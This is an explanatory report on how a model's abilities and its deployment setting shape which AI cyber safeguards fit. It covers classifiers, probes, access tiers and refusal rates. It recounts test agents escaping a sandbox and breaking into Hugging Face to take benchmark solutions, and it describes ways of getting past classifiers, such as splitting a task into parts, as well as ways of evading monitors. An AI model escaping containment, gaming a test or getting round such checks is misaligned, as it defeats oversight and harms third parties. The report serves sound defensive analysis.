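# How deployment and model characteristics determine which AI cyber safeguards are appropriate

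## What AI cyber safeguards are and where they act

An AI cyber safeguard is a measure meant to reduce the chance that an AI model enables or carries out a harmful cyberattack. Developers, the organisations that train the models, usually combine several. They train a model to decline some requests, run separate filters on what users type and what the model answers, check who their users are, and search account activity for signs of abuse. Safeguards have become more necessary as models have become better at hacking. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes strong evidence that, by February 2026, criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI in their operations.

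The same safeguard can be useful in one place and harmful or pointless in another. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. A filter that blocks requests to write exploits is useful on a public chatbot, because the developer knows almost nothing about the users, and some of them could not write an exploit themselves. The same filter obstructs a hospital's security team, which may need a working exploit quickly to find out whether a flaw in the hospital's own machines is dangerous. In *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's threat-sharing body, describes a fear among his peers that the newest AI tools will cut the timeline of an attack from months or days to hours and minutes. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can leave out the filter, because it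 is a separate program on the developer's servers.

The hospital example is invented, but Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, met the same obstacle in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff investigating a break-in sent the attacker's commands and code to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change), on their own servers. With it, they worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

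### Dual use and the stages of an attack

The filters could not tell attackers from defenders because both need much the same things. An ability that serves both attack and defence is usually called dual use, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds that all security capabilities are dual use. The clearest example is finding vulnerabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that organisers had planted in real software for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A defender can use a list of vulnerabilities to patch the software and an attacker can use it to break in, and both can get the list with an identical request.

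Cyber activities are dual-use to different degrees. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, among the activities with little or no legitimate defensive application, and the company blocks it by default. A question about how a piece of malware survives a restart is harder to classify, because both an analyst trying to remove the malware and a criminal trying to copy it would ask it.

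Most attacks run through several stages, and the break-in at Hugging Face went through all of them. The attackers were AI agents, models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skill on a test called ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). The agents chose Hugging Face as a target because they inferred that it might hold the solutions to the test. They then found flaws, including two places where Hugging Face's data-processing system would run code hidden inside a dataset. They exploited these with a malicious dataset, which gave them a foothold on one machine. They took fuller control of that machine, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. Finally, they took test solutions from the production database. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had reported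 an AI system carrying out an attack from start to finish in the real world.

A safeguard rarely covers every stage of an attack, and it doesn't need to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises developers to identify the steps that hold attackers back most and focus on denying help with those. The early stages are hard to police because reading up on a company's public systems looks like ordinary research. Later stages show clearer signs of an attack. IT Brief lists exploit development, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine than one's account should have) and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) among the activities that Anthropic blocks on its public model Claude Fable 5.

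### Five families of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) sorts safeguards into five families. The paper covers weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts on its own as well as hacking, and the Forum's February 2026 report applies the families to hacking specifically. Some safeguards act on the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its answers. Others act on the system around the model or on the world outside. Where a safeguard acts determines who must keep control of what for it to keep working.

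**Capability limitation** tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights. A developer can filter hacking material from the training data, or try afterwards to make the model unlearn it. If this worked well, nobody would need to monitor the model for writing exploits, because it would be unable to write them. The approach has had little use in cybersecurity so far. Defence depends heavily on knowledge of attacks, and the Forum warns that removing all of that knowledge would severely degrade the model for legitimate work. Dangerous skills can also emerge from harmless-looking material. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that strong coding ability, which every developer wants, is itself useful for attacks. Users can also restore missing knowledge by pasting it into the prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further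 on a smaller set of data. Capability limitation therefore requires the developer to control the original training and someone to control any later training.

**Behavioural alignment** also changes the weights, but it leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes how the model uses it. Its best-known form is refusal training. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then rewards it for answers that people or another AI system prefer. In one example from the Forum, security experts compare two answers about SQL injection, a way of slipping commands to a database through an input such as a web form. One answer spells out the technique, while the other explains it along with the defences. The experts prefer the second, and their preference is used to train the model to give answers like it.

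The learned behaviour is stored in the weights, so it goes wherever the model goes, but it is shallow. The Forum cites research in which fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples was enough to undo it, so it lasts only while someone controls who can fine-tune the model. A bypass, which gets past the safeguard through prompting, requires no training.

**Detection and intervention** changes the system around the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The simplest tool is a classifier, a separate automated system that scores requests or answers and can block them. A linear probe uses less compute. It reads the model's internal activity as it works and can detect signs of exploit-writing before the answer is finished. Other tools track an account over time and can flag a user who sends many questions about increasingly specific exploit techniques within an hour, even if no single question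 triggers a filter.

The operator can respond to a flagged request by blocking the answer, ending the session, passing the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, going to the police. It can also hand the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with certain cyber requests to Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). These tools all require traffic to pass through machines where the developer, or a company it trusts, can inspect and stop it. A probe also requires access to the model's internals. Even with all this access in place, an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts.

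**Access control** limits who may use a model, which version they get, and what the model itself may access. Developers manage users' access through identity checks, staged releases and access tiers, which are levels of permission with their own safeguards. In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, one tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and a higher one covers authorised penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Sandboxes are closed environments that limit the model's access to files, networks and tools. The developer therefore has to control how people reach the model and know who they are, and whoever runs the sandbox has to control the machine. The Forum acknowledges several weaknesses: people forge credentials and change employers, some insiders are themselves threats, and a small organisation may lack the staff to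 pass strict vetting.

**Ecosystem measures** act on the outside world. Developers share what they learn about attackers, support defensive research, and find and report flaws so that others can fix them. After the July incident, OpenAI told the vendor about the previously unknown flaw its agents had used to reach the internet. A patch for such a flaw protects against any attacker, including one who runs a downloaded model with no safeguards. It works without anyone controlling a model, but the vendor has to write it and customers have to install it. Firms also have to deal with privacy law and commercial secrecy before they can share warnings.

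The families of safeguards overlap. The list of ecosystem measures in the Forum's cyber report includes programmes that give vetted defenders stronger models, but such programmes are also a form of access control. The role of developer control is clearer. Once outsiders have a copy of the weights, the developer can no longer rely on its classifiers or identity checks. The remaining protections are the safeguards trained into the model, which last only as long as nobody trains them out, and the defences that everyone else maintains.

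### What the Forum leaves open

The Forum declines to say which safeguards a developer should use. It writes that the appropriateness and effectiveness of any safeguard "depends on the model's characteristics and deployment context", and that the report "does not prescribe an ideal combination of techniques". It adds that many of the measures still need research to show that they work. This is unhelpful to a reader who has to choose a safeguard, but prescribing a fixed combination would probably have been worse because the methods have had so little validation.

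A model's characteristics include its ability, meaning what it can do at each stage of an attack and how that compares with other models an attacker could get. Another is its autonomy, or how far it can carry on without a person directing it.

The deployment context includes the users, the channel, the model's tools, and who can see the requests and the model's actions. Users may be anonymous members of the public or named staff of a security firm. The channel may be the developer's own service, another company's product or a download, and it can rule out access by itself. Anthropic, for example, does not offer its highest cyber tier through third-party platforms, however well qualified the applicant. Tools matter because a model that can run commands on a live network can do damage that a chatbot could only describe. A customer with confidential data may have good reason to let nobody see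 the requests or actions.

The last factor is reversibility, meaning whether the developer can still correct a mistake. OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the research prototype that had taken part in the break-in because it held the only copies. It could not have done this with a model it had published.

### Three ways to misfit

A safeguard can be wrong for its setting because it **does not stop the attacker**. The attacker may bypass it. Bengio and colleagues report that, in tests on models released up to July 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. The attacker may also switch to a capable open-weight model and work offline, where no provider can monitor them. When such a model is available, even a perfect filter on a hosted model only protects against people who have no comparable alternative or do not look for one.

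It can also **stop the defender**. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured this on 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had made while defending live systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, the routine work of closing off openings an attacker might use, but no questions about log files. They refused 21.8% of requests in which the students said they were authorised, against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused requests and resubmitted them, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7%.

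The exact percentages deserve some caution because the models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. The result about authorisation still makes sense, because anyone can claim to be a defender and a model has little reason to believe them. A developer that wants to treat defenders differently therefore has to verify who they are outside the conversation.

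Some blocking of defenders is deliberate. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to trigger on requests that it knew were probably benign, with a much larger safety margin than at any earlier launch. It accepted the annoyance in order to miss fewer dangerous requests. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers just as strong.

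The remaining mismatch, a safeguard that guards against the wrong scenario, is easy to overlook because the safeguard may work as designed. OpenAI had production classifiers to stop users from using its models for high-risk cyber activity. For the ExploitGym test, it turned them off and reduced the models' refusals to measure their maximum capabilities. No malicious user was involved. A sandbox separated the agents from the internet, and its only opening was an internal server for installing software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that server and escaped. OpenAI has since concluded that it needs stronger protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests, which its safeguards for customers did not cover.

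These mismatches need different fixes, and the fixes can conflict. A stricter filter may stop more attackers, but it will also stop more defenders. On the commercial models that July, it would have blocked even more of Hugging Face's forensic work, and it would not have affected a test that ran with the filter off. Hugging Face did not treat its lockout as a reason to oppose safety measures on hosted models, and OpenAI responded by admitting the company to its trusted access programme, which left the public filter unchanged.

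## How a model's abilities and design change the safeguard it needs

Before deciding whom to exempt from a filter, a developer has to decide how much protection the model needs. Most large developers tie that decision to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their policies require further assessment or stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by the research non-profit METR, lists such thresholds in nine of them.

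### Two thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum found versions of the same two cyber thresholds in most of its members' policies. A model crosses the non-expert threshold when it significantly helps people with little hacking skill carry out sophisticated attacks. It crosses the autonomy threshold when it can carry out an attack from start to finish without a human.

The thresholds call for different safeguards. A novice has to keep asking the model what to do next, so a refusal at a hard step can leave them stuck. An autonomous model needs only a goal, and its user may never read the many steps it then takes, so someone has to monitor what it does and be able to stop it. It could also attack many targets at once and around the clock, which a person can't.

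The table paraphrases four companies' thresholds as the Forum recorded them in January 2026.

| Company | Attacker | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Give material help, beyond other public research and tools, with discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
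| Microsoft (critical level) | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert | Help the low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or let the expert carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Meta (first of three cyber outcomes) | None specified | Automate the whole break-in to a company-sized network that follows best security practice |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | None needed, beyond someone to set a goal | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target |

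Meta's threshold requires a model to act alone, while Amazon's does not. Most policies focus on low-skilled attackers. Microsoft's threshold is unusual in covering experts, although the Forum acknowledges that highly skilled, well-resourced groups may be able to do the most harm.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, still used almost the same wording. That wording may soon change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the policy behind it, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

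Under that policy, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the higher Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the company held back some of its largest training runs until it had met new security requirements. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, which is a good argument for protecting models this early.

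Applying a threshold still takes judgement. The Forum points out that companies have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or what counts as state-of-the-art security. Two developers could run the same tests on the same model and disagree about whether it needs more protection.

### Uplift depends on the alternatives

Amazon's threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond other public research and tools. Safety researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more the model helps an attacker than the best available alternative would. In an invented example, a novice breaks into a certain kind of network in 30% of attempts with a new model and in 5% with the best alternative, so the uplift is 25 percentage points. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that gets the novice to 28%, the uplift falls to two points. The first model's abilities haven't changed, but blocking it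 now prevents far fewer break-ins.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones, which people can reach only through the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from Moonshot AI had matched one of Anthropic's strongest models from June on three simulated company networks. On one of them, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks.

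Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi completed AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. For attacks like those in the three easier simulations, a filter on Mythos 5 would therefore withhold little that an attacker could not get by downloading Kimi. The same filter on GPT-6.2 Astra would restrict access to an ability that Kimi did not show.

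The gap also varies by skill. When UK and US government testers had the earlier Kimi K3 write exploits for flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, it did much worse than the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer should therefore estimate uplift separately for each step of an attack. A lower price is also a form of uplift for someone who wants to attack many targets. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and AISI found that the two models got equally far.

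A developer can fix the baseline to a particular date. In one of the biological thresholds that METR quotes, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's progress cannot reduce the model's uplift. A fixed baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has added in total, while a moving one is better for judging whether one more filter would achieve anything. But a moving baseline lets every developer cite the others' models as a reason to relax its own safeguards. If they all do so, the total risk rises while each model's uplift still looks small.

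Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that attackers would use it before defenders had hardened critical software. The argument over the model was largely about uplift. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the case for restricting it is much weaker if older models can do most of the same things.

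### How testers measure ability

Much of the evidence in such arguments comes from capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in to read it. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The tasks are easy to score and repeat, but they are simpler than a real attack because the model is told there is something to find.

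The model may also have seen the test's solutions during training. OpenAI worried about this after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-writing, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

AISI uses results on its short tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then exceeded the trend by so much that the test could barely measure its horizon. It solved all six of the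 longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. The expert times are rough because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, come closer to a real attack because the model has to plan and connect many steps. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The Mythos Preview results came from a newer version than the one AISI first tested, so a developer can't assume that early test results still apply to the model it ships. Both networks were small and undefended, and AISI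 gave the models initial access.

Zero Energy is a harder test because it has stronger security controls and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

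Even this test somewhat overstated the model's abilities. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so OpenAI can use the result to judge how strong its safeguards need to be, but it needs a separate test of whether they are strong enough.

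Other testers use real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models had to find unknown flaws in software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% at each of these levels, and neither model solved any at the top level, above hard. Astra scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people can't reliably judge which challenges will be difficult for a model.

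All these scores depend on the model's tools and computing budget. For its short tasks, AISI uses a simple scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The scores therefore understate what the models can do, but without the token limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. On the ranges, AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving with more. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold should therefore test it with the tools and budget of a serious attacker. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

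*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview for the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in exploit-writing, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding vulnerabilities. The number of reported vulnerabilities rose sharply after Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. But spending on the search had also risen, according to a summary of the review on the website jc-aiwiki, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the model. On this evidence, Anthropic had a better case for restricting help with writing exploits than with finding vulnerabilities.

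None of these tests includes novices, so none directly measures uplift for them. A controlled trial can do this by giving one group of novices the model and another the usual tools, setting both groups the same tasks and comparing the results. The Forum mentions search engines as a possible comparison, but an attacker can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a trial that gives the second group only search engines will exaggerate the uplift. A trial is also of little use for assessing the autonomy threshold, because an autonomous model needs no human partner.

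### Why removing the knowledge works poorly

If a model is dangerously good at hacking, its developer can try to reduce that ability. The developer can filter the training data, train the finished model further so that it unlearns the ability, or teach it plausible but false information. The Forum describes the last two methods as largely experimental.

The main difficulty is that finding a flaw, fixing it and exploiting it draw on much the same skill. To find a flaw, a model must work out what a program will do with unusual input and notice where this differs from what the programmer intended. It needs the same understanding to write a good fix. Staff at AISI spent two weeks using various models to search a test copy of their own research platform, and they found and fixed a mistake in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In its exploit test, Astra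 used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. A model that couldn't write exploits might never have found them.

Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from the rest in biology than in cybersecurity. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs fairly specific information, such as how to grow and handle a particular organism, and most people who use a model for code, letters or even biology homework never need it. A developer could leave much of it out of the training data without most users noticing. The attacker also has to do physical work. One of the Meta scenarios that METR quotes involves small groups who can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. A model can't do this work for them just by answering questions, whereas a model used for hacking can run its own code immediately.

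The separation isn't complete in biology either, because vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. But a model probably can't work out a delicate laboratory procedure from general principles, because it has no laboratory to test its guesses in. With software, it can try something, read the error message and try again. Constantin reports that the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Deleting descriptions of known hacking techniques would do little to stop a model that can rediscover them this way.

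### Design features that affect monitoring

Since developers mostly leave a model's hacking ability in place, they have to monitor how people and models use it. Some monitoring tools depend heavily on the model's design.

A linear probe is the clearest example of a safeguard that must be fitted to a particular model. At any chosen layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. If the score passes a set limit, the system flags or blocks the answer. Developers find the weights by running harmful and harmless examples through that model. Further training can change what the numbers in *h* represent, so the old weights may pick out the wrong pattern.

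For this reason, developers typically have to retrain a probe for each version of a model, according to the Forum. If a company releases an update with the old probe, the probe may catch much less without producing an error message. Probes can also struggle with unfamiliar examples, and their accuracy depends on which layers they read and how the developer combines the scores over a long answer. A classifier that reads only text is easier to reuse with a new model, though it still needs testing on that model's answers.

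Developers can save money by using a smaller model as the text monitor, but the Forum warns that this reduces accuracy. The loss probably matters more as the main model gets stronger. A small monitor may detect a well-known hacking program but miss a tool that Astra has just built. A second copy of the strong model would be better at identifying such tools, but it would add cost and delay, and a bypass that works on one copy may work on the other. A small monitor is still useful where the forbidden act is easy to recognise. For example, it can detect that a model is contacting a server outside the permitted network without analysing the exploit that made the connection possible.

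Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read that reasoning as well as the commands. A plan to escape from a sandbox may be obvious there long before it shows up in the commands. OpenAI uses classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised.

Written reasoning helps a monitor only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. A model that writes a harmless explanation and then does something else will get past any monitor that trusts the explanation, so it makes sense to check the model's actions as well. Penalising incriminating thoughts in training is risky, because the model could learn to leave them out and act as before.

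Models also differ in what they do when nobody is trying to misuse them. After the July break-in, OpenAI gave two models very hard exploit-writing tasks and placed honeypots (decoy targets) in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never did. A developer therefore can't tell from skill alone how closely it needs to contain a model. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may leave a decoy alone because it recognises it as one. OpenAI released Astra with the extra monitoring anyway, as a second layer of defence.

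## Refusals and classifiers on models the developer hosts

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can run checks before, during and after each response. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show how much difference these checks can make. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. If Fable gives an attacker less help than Mythos, that is because of the safeguards Anthropic runs around it.

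### The path of a request

Suppose a user gives a hosted model the source code of a web application and asks it to find a vulnerability and write an exploit. The first safeguard is refusal training, which has already changed the model's weights to make some answers less likely. When the request arrives, an input classifier scores it for signs of harm and can block it. If the request gets through, the model either refuses or starts to answer. An output classifier scores the answer and can cut it off partway. The user receives an answer, a notice that the system has blocked the request, or an answer from a weaker model.

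Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a linear probe that screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. That model takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic therefore runs the slower check only on flagged traffic. The probe reads Fable 5's internal activations, so Fable 5 has to start processing a request before the probe can score it.

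To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to imitate the bypasses that worried it most, and added attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers those the main route to widespread abuse.

The system may take a while to step in. On ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test mentioned earlier, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The early steps of writing an exploit probably look much like ordinary debugging, so a classifier that fired on the first turn would also stop many programmers. The delay does little harm if the attack needs hundreds of turns, but an attacker who only needs a hint may get it before the safeguards step in.

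On most interfaces, when the classifiers flag a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A programmer who set off the classifiers by accident still gets a competent answer. An attacker gets roughly the help that Opus 4.8 would have given anyway, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 adds no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, reaching 78% of the intermediate goals compared with 40%.

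The weaker model is also easier to misuse. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, on mostly simple tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a commentary on the later Fable 5.1, notes that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. The handover is therefore safe only as long as Opus 4.8's skill is limited enough for attackers' access to it to be acceptable.

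### What each check can know about the user

The model has access to the whole conversation, including what users write about themselves, but it can't verify any of it. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that an operator adds to every conversation, can also change the model's behaviour considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests of the model's own refusals with the classifiers switched off. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests. With the prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, that figure rose to 99.53%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The tests covered 16 policy areas, so they provide little evidence about hacking in particular. They show that a customer who builds on the model without a system prompt gets weaker refusals than a user of the app, even though the weights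 are identical.

An input classifier evaluates only the user's request. A request to find flaws in some code might produce a list of minor style problems or an exploit for breaking into a bank's systems, depending on the code and the model's skill. An output classifier can use the answer itself to assess what it would enable. Neither classifier can determine whether the bank has hired the user to test its defences, because the exploit would be the same either way.

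A user's stated purpose is poor evidence of their real one. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, tested this for Irregular, a company that studies the security of AI models. They asked three leading models to search cloud storage for files with names such as "password", download them and delete the past day's activity logs. All three refused when the request had an openly malicious introduction, but complied when only the introduction changed. A real attacker would not include the malicious introduction. Honesty may not help defenders either, since the models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused students more often when the students said they were authorised.

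Attackers can also hide their purpose by splitting up the work. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known vulnerabilities out of Fable 5.1. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal but allowed requests for individual parts, such as a fix and a test to confirm it, or a small general-purpose utility. The testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would make the uplift small. Still, the result shows that checks that judge one request at a time can miss an attack split into parts. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread across many requests.

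### Where to set the cut-off

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer has to choose the cut-off above which the system blocks. Harmful and harmless requests have overlapping scores, because a penetration tester and an attacker may type the same sentence, so no cut-off separates the two groups completely.

Two rates describe how well a cut-off works: recall, the share of malicious requests that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises both, so the developer misses fewer attacks but obstructs more legitimate users. Better training can improve both rates at once by separating the scores of malicious and legitimate requests, but a developer in a hurry may have to improve one rate at the expense of the other. After a bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, Anthropic trained a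 new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

Even a small false-positive rate matters when malicious requests are rare. For example, if a public service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Only about one in a thousand flagged requests would be malicious.

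The general formula is short. If *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are real attacks is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Because *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *f*. With perfect recall, the classifier would catch only one more attack a day. For half of the flags to be real attacks, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

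Because nearly all flags in this example fall on innocent users, the developer needs a mild response to a single flag. If it suspended an account each time, it could suspend about a thousand innocent users for every attacker. Handing the request to a weaker model disrupts an innocent user much less, which is a good argument for Anthropic's design. Even then, the filter is worth having only if stopping one malicious request prevents more harm than about a thousand wrongful interruptions cause. That is plausible for a new exploit against hospital software, but less so for help that the attacker could get from a model on their own computer.

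A second check can increase the share of flagged requests that are attacks. If a slower classifier re-examines the flagged requests, again catching 99% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it would leave 98 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate requests, or about one attack in every eleven flags. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because an unusual but legitimate request may well look suspicious to both.

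### The same classifier on a security platform

The 1% false-positive rate in the example is an average over very different users. Suppose 1% of the public service's legitimate requests are security work that resembles an attack, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of everything else. The overall rate is still about 1%, but about 90,000 of the 100,000 wrongful flags fall on people doing security work, while most other users will hardly notice the filter.

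The same classifier, with the same cut-off, could also run on a platform that only security teams use. These users write exploits, test passwords and analyse malware all day, so 80% of their legitimate requests resemble an attack. The figures are again illustrative.

| | Public service | Security platform |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious requests | 100 | 1 |
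| Legitimate requests that resemble an attack | 1% | 80% |
| Share of those that the classifier flags | 90% | 90% |
| Share of other legitimate requests that it flags | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall false-positive rate | about 1% | about 72% |
| Legitimate requests flagged per day | about 100,000 | about 72,000 |
| Attacks flagged per day | 99 | 1, almost always |

The classifier treats each kind of request as before, but its false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 72% because the mix of requests is different. On the security platform, it blocks about 72,000 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. A vendor's false-positive rate is therefore of little use to a deployer (an organisation that offers a model made by someone else) unless the vendor measured it on similar traffic.

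Raising the filter's cut-off wouldn't help much, because a cut-off high enough to allow legitimate exploit-writing would also allow an attacker's. The operator can do better by finding out who its customers are, which may justify relaxing the filter for verified users.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories to decide what its public classifiers should block. The table paraphrases these categories as they stood when Fable 5 returned to service in July.

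| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
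| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

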